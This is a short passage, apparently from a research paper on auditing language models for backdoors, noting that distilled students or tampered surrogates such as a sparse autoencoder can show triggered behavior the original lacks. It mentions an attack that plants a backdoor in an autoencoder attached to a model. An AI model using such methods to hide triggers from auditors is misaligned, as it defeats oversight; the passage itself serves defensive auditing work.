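A student can also show triggered behavior that its teacher does not, as Chen and colleagues found with image classifiers. Wang and Zhao attribute this to triggers that fool clean models. Someone could also have tampered with the surrogate after it was fitted. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers an attacker who can't change the language model and instead plants the backdoor in a single autoencoder attached to it. An auditor who finds triggered behavior in a surrogate therefore needs to try the same input on the original,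 with no surrogate attached, before concluding that the original has a backdoor.
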